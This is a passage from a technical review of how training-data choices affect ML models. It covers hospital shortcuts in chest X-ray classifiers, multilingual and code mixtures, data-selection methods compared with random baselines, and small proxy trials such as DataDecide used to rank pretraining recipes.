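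An average can also hide losses for some patients. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for such losses in four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images. The four collections make six pairs, and either member of a pair can be the original source, so predicting nine labels, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, gave 108 tasks.

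In each task, the researchers trained one neural network on images from one hospital and another on images from two, then tested both networks on new images from both hospitals. They divided the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded accuracy on the group where each network did worst. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this *worst-group accuracy* in 47 of the 108 tasks (43 per cent). The count includes small falls as well as large ones. The result is surprising because the added images made the training data more like the test data.

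Adding data from a second hospital increases the number of images and also changes where they come from. To separate these effects, Compton and colleagues randomly cut the two-hospital set down to the size of the original one. The share of tasks that got worse rose to 51 per cent. At equal size, mixing the hospitals therefore hurt about as often as it helped, and some of the benefit in the main experiment came from having more images. However, because the total was fixed, this control measures the effect of replacing some of the original images rather than adding to them.

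### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

Compton and colleagues attribute most of the falls in performance to differences in disease rates. For example, 40 per cent of CheXpert's images are labelled as showing fluid around the lungs, compared with 6 per cent of PadChest's. In the combined data, an image's source is a useful predictor of whether the patient is ill, although it gives a doctor no information about that patient's lungs.

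In a small example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays. The disease is present in 400 patients at A but only 50 at B. Its only visible sign is a shadow, which appears in 80 per cent of diseased patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones at both hospitals.

The training images from hospital A contain 440 shadows, 320 of them in diseased patients. A model trained only on these images learns to report disease whenever it finds a shadow, and it is right 80 per cent of the time in every group at both hospitals. Adding hospital B's images adds 230 shadows, but only 40 of them are in diseased patients. A model that can recognise B's images makes 50 errors on them if it calls them all healthy, compared with 200 if it reports disease whenever it finds a shadow.

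| Test group | Trained on A | Trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, diseased | 80% | 80% |
| A, healthy | 80% | 80% |
| B, diseased | 80% | 0% |
| B, healthy | 80% | 100% |
| All images | 80% | 87.5% |

Overall accuracy has gone up, but the model now misses every diseased patient at B. If it could not tell the hospitals apart, it would keep the original rule, because 360 of the 670 shadows in the combined data belong to diseased patients.

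Real networks can easily distinguish images from different hospitals. Compton and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal activations of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the training data. An 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of an image was enough to separate MIMIC and CheXpert from the other two collections with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

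The pattern of errors is also consistent with networks using the hospital as a clue. A network that does this should improve on diseased patients at the hospital with the higher disease rate and on healthy patients at the other, and get worse on the remaining two groups. This happened in 37 of the 47 tasks where worst-group accuracy fell. The harm was usually greater when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original. Adding a second hospital nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but seldom with pneumonia, perhaps because pneumonia is harder to see and so other clues help the network more.

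These results are compatible with those of Zech and colleagues, who found in 2018 that training on data from two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUC. As in the example, the average can improve while performance on one group gets worse.

### Making the disease rates equal

As a remedy, Compton and colleagues tested discarding healthy images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. In the example, B would keep its 50 diseased patients and only 75 of its 950 healthy ones. The shadow would then mean the same at both hospitals, but B would lose seven eighths of its data.

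Balancing improved the two-hospital model in 45 of the 47 tasks where adding the second hospital's data had hurt performance, but the balanced model beat training on one hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing hurt performance in 26 of the 61 tasks where the added data had not, probably because it removed images. Overall, adding balanced data from the second hospital still lowered worst-group accuracy in 27 per cent of tasks, and in 16 per cent when the total dataset size was held equal. Balancing removes the overall link between hospital and disease, but the two can remain linked among images that look alike.

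Adding data may be better than discarding them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found the same kind of shortcut in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They trained a robot arm on one task filmed from one camera position and another task filmed from a second position. When they swapped the positions, the robot tended to ignore the instruction and perform the task it had seen from that position in training, and it succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 75 per cent, and the shortcut disappeared. This is one small experiment, but it suggests looking for data that connect two sources before collecting more of either.

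Language models can pick up such clues too. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the two answers came from different models, the trained model could learn their difference in style. It resisted harmful requests less well than a model trained only on answers it had generated itself, although general benchmark scores barely changed. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that neural networks can often identify which web dataset a passage of pretraining text came from. Merging web datasets may not do the same damage as merging X-rays, however, because next-word prediction has no separate label like "diseased", and knowing the source of a text may legitimately help a model predict its next word.

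### Adding languages

The trade-off between more data and less similar data appears again, more clearly, when developers add languages to a language model. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the amount of English in two ways. In one series, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so English replaced text in other languages. Loss on those languages held steady until English reached about 40 per cent of the data, then rose. In the other series, the models always received 90 billion tokens of the other languages, with English added on top. Loss on the other languages barely rose, even when English made up 60 per cent of the data. English did harm mainly by displacing other text, but a fixed-size experiment alone would have made the harm look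 like an effect of English itself.

Foroutan and colleagues also raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping English at 40 billion tokens. When each language kept its natural share of the remaining data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages received more than that, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707. The researchers attribute such increases to the noisier text available in rare languages and to the models' limited capacity.

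Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how pairs of languages affect each other. They trained a model on one language for $d = 42$ billion tokens, then counted how many tokens, $d_{\text{bi}}$, a model trained half on that language and half on another needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

$$\frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}.$$

A score of zero means the bilingual model needed exactly $d$ tokens of the first language, so the second language made no difference. A positive score means the second language helped, and a negative score means it interfered. The study measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the remaining scores in a 38-by-38 table of languages.

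Similarity predicted the result on average, as it had for hospitals. Language pairs that share a script had a mean score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that do not, so even related languages often interfered. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But how much one language helped another was almost no guide to how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 between the two. Longpre and colleagues also estimate that serving four times as many languages, without reducing performance on the existing ones, takes about 2.7 times the data and a model 1.4 times as large.

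Results from later stages of training are also mixed. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding one other language to English fine-tuning data improved performance on English tasks in 75 per cent of the configurations tested. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), task data written only in English raised a model's accuracy on mathematics in Tamil from 55.7 to 84.3 per cent, but English data for a retrieval task lowered Tamil retrieval from 93.7 to 67.0 per cent. English retrieval changed by less than 3 points, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the drop in Tamil.

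### Adding code and mathematics

Many developers include program code in pretraining because earlier studies found that it improves reasoning in general. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They removed either the code or the mathematics and replaced it with more of the remaining data. The model trained with code was much better at programming than the model trained without it, but scored 14 per cent lower on average across mathematics benchmarks. The two models scored about the same on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, but the model trained with code scored 23 per cent lower on the harder MATH benchmark. Including mathematics text raised scores by 37 per cent on competitive programming problems from CodeForces and lowered them by 17 per cent on CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code.

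Zhao and colleagues think that earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because those studies defined code more broadly. One of them counted web formats such as Markdown and HTML as code, although these contain a lot of ordinary explanation. Zhao and colleagues counted only standalone programs as code and kept text that mixes code with explanation in the training data of both models. Two teams that report the effect of "adding code" may therefore have added different kinds of data. Also, because the budget was fixed, removing the code made room for more mathematics, so part of code's apparent harm may come from having less mathematics in the data.

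Code looks more helpful in fine-tuning experiments. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares four training options across 14 base models. One of the two options with code, either code alone or an equal mix of code and text, gave the best result on 64 per cent of natural-language tasks. Chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent.

### Formal languages before ordinary text

Some researchers add data that contain no human language. In *pre-pretraining*, a model first trains on an artificial language, such as long strings of correctly matched brackets, and then on ordinary text. Researchers hope this teaches the model to keep track of nested structure. A study of English, based on one run with a billion-parameter model, reported that pre-pretraining reduced the number of training tokens needed to reach a given performance by 33 per cent.

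Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish. Their models trained for 500 steps on brackets and 10,000 on text. They tried four bracket languages, two of which let pairs of brackets cross, and two tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. They ran every setup with three random seeds. For the smallest models, they report whether the three runs agreed:

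| Language | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The method works reliably in English at this size, and one combination of bracket language and tokenizer helped in all six languages. Outside English, only 13 of 40 setups gave a consistent gain. Riazhskykh and colleagues checked whether more than 20 properties of the languages, such as sentence length and word structure, could explain the results, and found almost no relation. The models were small and were trained on only 655 million tokens, so larger models may behave differently. In the 22 mixed setups, a team that trained each model once could have reported either a gain or a loss, depending on the seed.

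## Selected data compared with random data

Developers often have far more data than they want to train on, and researchers have proposed many methods for finding the most useful part. Most of these methods score every example and keep those with the highest scores. If the score identifies useful data, a model trained on the selected examples should perform better than one trained on examples drawn at random, which is the simplest way to choose without a score.

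### Why random selection is the right control

Many papers compare the selected examples with the full dataset instead. This is a weaker test, because a random subset can also beat the full dataset. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports five-seed average scores for models fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples from each of three collections. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the random subset of Alpaca-GPT4 scored 66.8 and all 52,000 examples scored 64.0. Random subsets also scored higher than the full dataset for the other two collections. With Llama 3 8B, the full dataset scored higher for all three. If a selected subset beats the full dataset with the Qwen model, the reason may therefore be only that this model does better with less of the data.

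Selected data should be compared with several random sets of the same size, to show how much results vary by chance. A fair comparison also counts the computation used for scoring. Suppose scoring a pool takes as much computation as training on 50,000 examples. A team that scores the pool and trains on 10,000 selected examples could have used the same computation to train on 60,000 random ones, so selection is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than those 60,000 would.

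Random selection is a surprisingly strong baseline because it keeps the pool's topics and sources in roughly their original proportions, while the highest-scoring examples often resemble one another. Selecting examples by their Data Shapley values has a similar problem when the most valuable examples overlap.

### How the methods score examples

A fine-tuning example usually consists of an instruction and an answer. A language model can score these examples. In the Alpagasus method, GPT-3.5 rates each one from 1 to 5, and the developer keeps the best. DEITA trains a cheaper model to do the rating, then builds the set step by step, checking each candidate's similarity to the examples already in it. SelectIT uses ratings from the model the developer plans to train. It words the rating request in several ways and lowers an example's score if the ratings differ.

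Other methods use *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which rises with the loss. Some developers keep the examples with the highest perplexity, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. Others keep the middle of the range, since very high perplexity can also be a sign of garbled text. A variant called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, compares two losses:

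$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the answer, given the instruction}}{\text{loss on the answer alone}}.$$

If adding the instruction lowers the model's loss on the answer from 2.0 to 1.2, the IFD is 0.6. A value near 1 means the instruction barely helped the model predict the answer, and the method treats such examples as the most instructive.

Two other methods need a small set of *queries*, which are examples of the task the developer cares about. LESS briefly trains the model on part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient for every query and every example in the pool, and compresses these gradients into short vectors. It selects examples whose gradients point in a similar direction to a query's, because training on them should lower the loss on that query.

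RDS+, short for representation-based data similarity, compares the model's internal activations instead. It runs each text of $L$ tokens through the model and averages the last layer's activations $h_i$, giving later tokens more weight because their activations reflect more of the text:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}.$$

The algorithm then goes through the queries in turn, each time adding the unused example whose vector $e$ is most similar to the query's, until the set is full. This *round-robin* rule prevents a few queries from determining the whole selection.

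### The negative results of 2024

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on small collections from a single source. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six of them on two large, varied pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples each time and compared the results with five random draws. Two of the methods aim for variety. DiverseEvol adds examples far from those already chosen, and ZIP looks for a set that is hard to compress because it contains little repetition. The table gives average scores across tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following.

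| Selection | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random draws | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
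| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |

If the methods were no better than random selection and no worse, they would beat the best of five random draws one time in six, or in about 4 of the 24 comparisons, and fall below the worst draw equally often. They actually beat the best draw 5 times and fell below the worst 10 times. None of the differences in the methods' favour was statistically significant, but the test could easily miss a consistent gain of one point because it pooled scores from benchmarks on which the models score anywhere from about 40 to 80.

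Some of the scores used to select data measured length. Instructions selected by IFD from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens, and the highest-loss rule favoured long answers. When Xia and colleagues clustered OpenHermes and took the highest-loss examples from each cluster, the average score rose from 47.6 to 52.5 for Llama 3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 for Qwen2. Selecting by token length within clusters gave Llama 3 scores of 56.2 with OpenHermes data and 55.5 with WildChat data, higher than with any random draw, but Qwen2 gained no such advantage.

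The study's setup also put LESS at a disadvantage. LESS is designed to find data for a particular task, but the researchers wanted one general-purpose model, so they used 1,000 random examples from the pool as queries, which did not represent any particular task.

*Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) tested selection methods in more than 60 configurations of the older LLaMA-7B model, using four datasets of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. On Dolly, a dataset written by a company's employees, IFD was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for selecting 10,000. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. Results also depended on the benchmark. Random selection came last on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but did much better on an average of seven tasks. A small trial could therefore mislead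 a developer who later changed the number of examples or the goal.

Scoring the data often cost more than training on a smaller subset could save. IFD scoring cost more than full training for all four datasets, and DEITA scoring did for three. For the largest dataset, renting computers to calculate IFD cost \$427, while training on the whole dataset cost \$216. Ratings from GPT-3.5 cost less than full training in every case, but far more than random selection.

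### Selecting from millions of examples

A larger pool contains more good examples, so a useful score should select better data from it. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with the data considered for Tülu 2, an openly documented model. They used the full pool of 5.8 million examples and a smaller pool of 200,000 drawn from it. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples chosen separately for each of seven tasks. In another, they fine-tuned it on 326,000 examples chosen for all seven together. "Balanced" random selection takes equal numbers from each source as far as possible.

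| Selection | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection, and even worse with the larger pool. RDS+ gained four points from the larger pool and beat balanced random selection by 9.4 points. It also beat the human-assembled Tülu 2 mixture, which had the same number of examples (326,000) and scored 49.5. LESS required too much compute to run on the full pool.

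RDS+ used information that random selection and perplexity did not, since its queries came from the same kinds of data as the benchmarks. Almost two thirds of its 9.4-point advantage came from two of the seven tasks, school mathematics and general chat. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the queries with prompts from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, the average for 326,000 examples hardly changed, at 50.4. But poorly matched queries can make selection much worse than drawing at random. With Llama 3.1 8B and a pool of 4.8 million examples from the later Tülu 3, the same replacement lowered the average from 76.1 to 67.3, while balanced random selection scored 74.7.

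### Counting the cost

Ivison and colleagues also compared the methods at equal total cost. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ arithmetic operations per token, and running it without training takes about $2N$. They assumed 2,048 tokens per example and trained on the selected data twice. For a pool of $P$ examples and a selection of $D$, their estimates are

$$C_{\text{random}} = 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{RDS+}} = 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 6ND + 2 \cdot 2048 \cdot 2NP.$$

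Scoring the pool therefore takes as much compute as training on $P/3$ more examples, or 1.9 million for the full Tülu 2 pool. The formula includes two passes over the pool, and a single pass would halve the compute. Scoring takes about 190 times as much compute as training for a selection of 10,000 examples, and about 6 times as much for 326,000.

At 10,000 examples, training on more random data would have been a better use of the extra computation. The method became worthwhile at about 326,000 examples. A model trained on that many selected examples matched one trained on the entire pool (50.9 and 50.8) and, by these formulas, required 39 per cent as much computation in total. The calculation assumes that a developer uses the scores only once, but a stored index of the pool can be reused for several tasks. A smaller model can also score the examples with only a modest loss of quality.

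Gradient scores take more compute. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *LESSER* that computing gradients takes 97 to 99.7 per cent of the total compute for LESS when it selects between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from a pool of 197,000. Their version uses gradients from only the model's output layer, which can be computed with one forward run, and reduces the compute for this step by a factor of 9.7. Scoring the pool would still take at least three times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

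### Which signals survive newer tests

RDS+ looked better than LESS in these comparisons, but the ranking depends on the pool and the task. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) used each method to sort a pool into ten groups by similarity to the queries, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. With LESS, training on groups closer to the queries reliably gave a lower loss on the queries. With RDS+, the relationship was weak, and on one task the most distant group gave the lowest loss.

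A lower loss did not guarantee better answers. In the closest group, a general-purpose text-similarity model gave better benchmark scores than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a higher loss. When Nayak and colleagues selected from 500 to 10,000 examples, LESS did best on three of the five tasks, but random selection often caught up as the sets grew. With a different pool, RDS+ and the text-similarity model matched or beat LESS. Fine-tuning on some selected sets did not improve the model, which comparing selection methods only with each other would not show.

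Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, studied why selecting training examples by difficulty often works worse than selecting them at random. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets, chosen at random or by one of five difficulty scores, and random selection often worked best. They then grouped each dataset into clusters and measured how much each subset's cluster proportions differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed least, and models trained on subsets that differed more tended to be less accurate, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. However, those correlations combine subsets of different sizes, and larger subsets would tend to be more representative and produce more accurate models anyway.

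Pandia and colleagues ran a more direct test by selecting for coverage alone. They divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and took one example from each. On the multiple-choice questions, this was about as good as random selection, which already covers a uniform dataset well. They also tested it on 50,000 examples from the much more varied Tülu 3 data, keeping between 1 and 25 per cent. Coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. With 5 per cent of the data, the model trained on examples selected for coverage scored 62.6 on MMLU, compared with 61.2 for random selection, but 31.8 on a programming test, compared with 36.5.

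*H-MSAE* (2026) reports more consistent gains from selecting data from a larger pool. Its method chooses 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples by combining coverage of many concepts with a measure of quality. Models of three sizes performed better when trained on this selection than on a random one or the full dataset.

### Reasoning data for small and large models

Difficulty may still help some models. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, gave the questions in a 12,000-problem mathematics dataset to two large models and collected their answers. For each question, they then chose either the answer that the smaller model about to be trained found most likely or the one it found least likely. The questions stayed the same, so only the answers differed. Averaging their results over ten benchmarks gives:

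| Model size (parameters) | Likely answers, 1 pass | Unlikely answers, 1 pass | Likely answers, 5 passes | Unlikely answers, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| 3 billion | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| 4 billion | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| 7 billion | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one pass through the data, every model did better when trained on likely answers than on unlikely ones. After five passes, the two largest models did slightly better with unlikely answers. Dang and colleagues explain that unlikely answers contain more new information for the model, but a small model lacks the capacity to absorb it. Their smallest model, when trained on unlikely answers, sometimes just repeated the question.

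The reversal for the larger models is only 1.0 and 1.5 points, and each score is the best among up to 20 checkpoints. The five models differ in their earlier training as well as their size. All are Qwen models, and one of the two sources of answers was a larger Qwen model, so choosing likely answers may partly have meant choosing that model's answers. The experiment also doesn't include randomly chosen answers for comparison. Still, it gives a good reason not to assume that a data selection rule that works for a small model or a short training run will work for a much larger model or a much longer run.

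### Pretraining text that resembles the benchmarks

Selection can more easily be worth the effort in pretraining, where the pool is enormous and training takes a lot of compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method called BETR, which looks for web documents that resemble benchmark questions. It converts the questions and a sample of 10 million documents into vectors. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question and scores each document by its best rank for any question. A small, fast classifier learns to recognise the top tenth of the sample and scores the rest of the pool. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, so the method does not need the test questions.

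The researchers trained more than 500 models and estimated how much training computation each dataset required to reach a given score on ten benchmarks. Training on unfiltered text, which for a pool this large amounts to a random sample, took 4.7 times as much computation as training on text chosen by BETR. Text chosen by DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, took 1.8 times as much as BETR's on one pool and 2.5 times as much on another. BETR's gain over unfiltered text varied by task, from 10.4 times for simple science questions to 1.8 times for identifying what pronouns refer to. Some of this gain may come from web pages that reword test questions. The researchers removed matching passages from only one of the two pools, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that this kind of filtering misses most rewordings.

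The best filter became less strict as training runs grew. On one pool, the estimated best share of the text to keep, in per cent, was

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5} \, C^{0.25},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. Ten times the computation therefore means keeping about 1.8 times as much text. Among the four shares tested, 3 per cent was best at $10^{20}$ operations, 10 per cent at around $10^{22}$ and 30 per cent at $10^{23}$. The last result is an extrapolation, since the models behind the formula used at most $6 \times 10^{21}$. These runs increased model size and training data together. When only the amount of data grew, the best filter changed much more slowly.

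Targeting the ten benchmarks raised the average score on them but lowered it on others. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the targeted text averaged 66.5 on the ten, compared with 64.8 for DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for DCLM-Baseline. When the text was chosen to target those 39 benchmarks instead, the model scored 46.4 on them and 65.0 on the original ten, so targeting a broader set sacrificed little performance. Targeting a single benchmark could greatly reduce scores on others. Text chosen to match HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, produced a score of 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. Text chosen to match MMLU itself produced a score of 53.0.

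### When selection works

Selection is most likely to beat random data when a developer can give good examples of what the model should do and the pool contains a lot of other material. Zhang and colleagues show this in reinforcement learning. They wanted to improve a model at Countdown, a number puzzle, but only 11.8 per cent of the problems in their pool were Countdown puzzles. Choosing problems by gradient similarity matched the final accuracy of random selection in 70 per cent fewer training steps, not counting the time spent on scoring. If the pool had contained only Countdown puzzles, random selection would already have supplied the right kind of problem.

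For a general-purpose model, the target has to be broad, or the model may improve on the chosen tasks but get worse at others. If the developer cannot state a target, covering a varied pool evenly is safer than taking the hardest examples. In either case, the money spent on scoring could buy more training on random data. Selection is therefore hard to justify for a single small fine-tuning run, but much easier to justify when the run is large or many runs can share the same scores.

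## Small trial runs as predictors of large ones

A developer may have dozens of candidate recipes for a pretraining run but only enough compute to carry out one at full size. Developers usually try the recipes on proxy models, which are small enough to train many times, and use the best one for the large model. This works if the best recipe for the small model is also the best for the large one. Researchers have tested how often that holds for target models of about a billion parameters and found that chance and the learning rate can both change the ranking of recipes.

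### How a trial works

A typical trial has four steps:

1. The data team draws a sample of each candidate recipe.
2. It trains a small model on each sample, with the same architecture, number of tokens and hyperparameters every time.
3. It scores the models on the same benchmarks or held-out text and ranks the recipes.
4. It passes the winning recipe to the team in charge of the large run, which usually tunes the hyperparameters for that recipe.

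Developers usually shrink the model and the amount of text together, keeping the number of tokens per parameter the same. A model with a tenth of the parameters is then trained on a tenth of the text, so it needs a hundredth of the compute.

The trial only has to put the recipes in the right order, not forecast the large model's score. Even the order may change with scale, because a recipe that does worse in small models can improve faster as models grow and end up ahead. A trial at one small size cannot reveal such a *crossover*. With the pretraining filter BETR, for example, the best share of the text to keep rose with the size of the run.

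### DataDecide

Researchers used to check this method by training one large model on the recipe that won the small trials. The model did well, but this didn't show whether a losing recipe would have done better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained large models on the losing recipes too. Their 25 recipes come from public collections such as Dolma, C4, FineWeb and DCLM. Some leave out a source, such as code or Reddit, while others apply a stricter quality filter or mix two collections.

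The researchers trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on every recipe, with three random seeds each. Training the 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. A full run used 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens at the largest size. To save compute, they stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest.

They tested the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each pair of recipes, the true winner was the one with the higher mean accuracy over its three 1-billion-parameter runs. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs for which a prediction names that winner:

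$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(A,B) \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A - \hat y_B) = \operatorname{sign}(y_A - y_B)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs of recipes (300 pairs for 25 recipes), $y$ is the large model's mean score and $\hat y$ is the predicted score. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

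Ranking the recipes by the scores of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80 per cent. Training one such model takes about 2 per cent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run, so trying all 25 recipes takes about half the compute of one large run. Decision accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. A partly trained larger model predicted about as well as a fully trained smaller one that had used the same compute.

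At 80 per cent decision accuracy, the trial gets about 60 of the 300 pairs wrong. Decision accuracy counts a mistake between two nearly equal recipes the same as a mistake between a good one and a bad one, so it does not measure how much performance a developer would lose by making the wrong choice.

Trials at several sizes could in principle detect a crossover, because they show how fast each recipe improves. Magnusson and colleagues tested this by fitting *scaling laws*, formulas that extrapolate from small models to large ones. Their standard version has two steps:

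$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

The first formula predicts the loss $L$ on a benchmark's answers from the training compute $C$, and the second converts that loss into accuracy. The researchers fitted the other parameters to the small models' results. They tried eight versions of the formulas, and none predicted the better recipe more often than single-size ranking did with the same compute. The standard version's accuracy forecasts were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the best version and 65.4 for the worst. An error of 3 points can easily exceed the difference between two good recipes.

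Ranking datasets by their results at a single model size worked well, so crossovers cannot be very common. But Magnusson and colleagues often saw trend lines cross, and they found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

### Why some benchmarks predict better than others

ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, gave useful rankings of the recipes with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. HellaSwag required far more compute. Predictions for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, were hardly better than guesses until they came from partly trained versions of the target models. A benchmark is useful in a trial only if scores differ more between recipes than between repeated runs of the same recipe. Among the predictable benchmarks, MMLU scores varied little between repeated runs, while ARC Easy scores differed widely between recipes.

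On a hard benchmark, nearly all small models score close to chance. Measuring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer can reveal differences that accuracy misses. Suppose better data raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.2, while a wrong answer stays at 0.3. The model still gets the question wrong, so the improvement doesn't show up in its accuracy.

When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models this way, decision accuracy exceeded 80 per cent on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks with 0.01 per cent of the target's compute, roughly what it took to train one of their 10-million-parameter models. They still judged the large models by accuracy, which is a more useful measure than the probabilities used to predict it. As the trial models approached the target size, their accuracy became a better predictor than their probabilities.

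Heineman and colleagues used the same models to compare the ordinary scores of 30 benchmarks with *bits per byte*, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length. These are some of their decision accuracies, in per cent, for predicting 1-billion-parameter rankings from 150-million-parameter models:

| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 93.0 | 93.0 |
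| HellaSwag (everyday descriptions) | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| Minerva MATH (hard mathematics) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Average score on all 30 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

Heineman and colleagues use the same measure for both model sizes, so the 90 per cent decision accuracy for Minerva MATH means that the small models usually identify the recipe that makes correct solutions more probable at 1 billion parameters. It does not measure how often they identify the recipe with which the large model solves more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested that on two mathematics benchmarks, and the predictions were hardly better than guessing. Models with 1 billion parameters may solve too few such problems for their scores to rank the recipes.

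Developers can estimate a benchmark's reliability without repeating any runs. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between recipes by the variation over a model's last few checkpoints. This *signal-to-noise ratio* correlated at 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the spread nor the variation predicted it well alone. To check that checkpoints can stand in for repeated runs, the researchers trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters with different starting parameters or data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between those runs also varied more between checkpoints. For trial models with 60 million parameters, averaging each model's score over its last checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. The 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios predicted the large models' ranking better than the whole test did.

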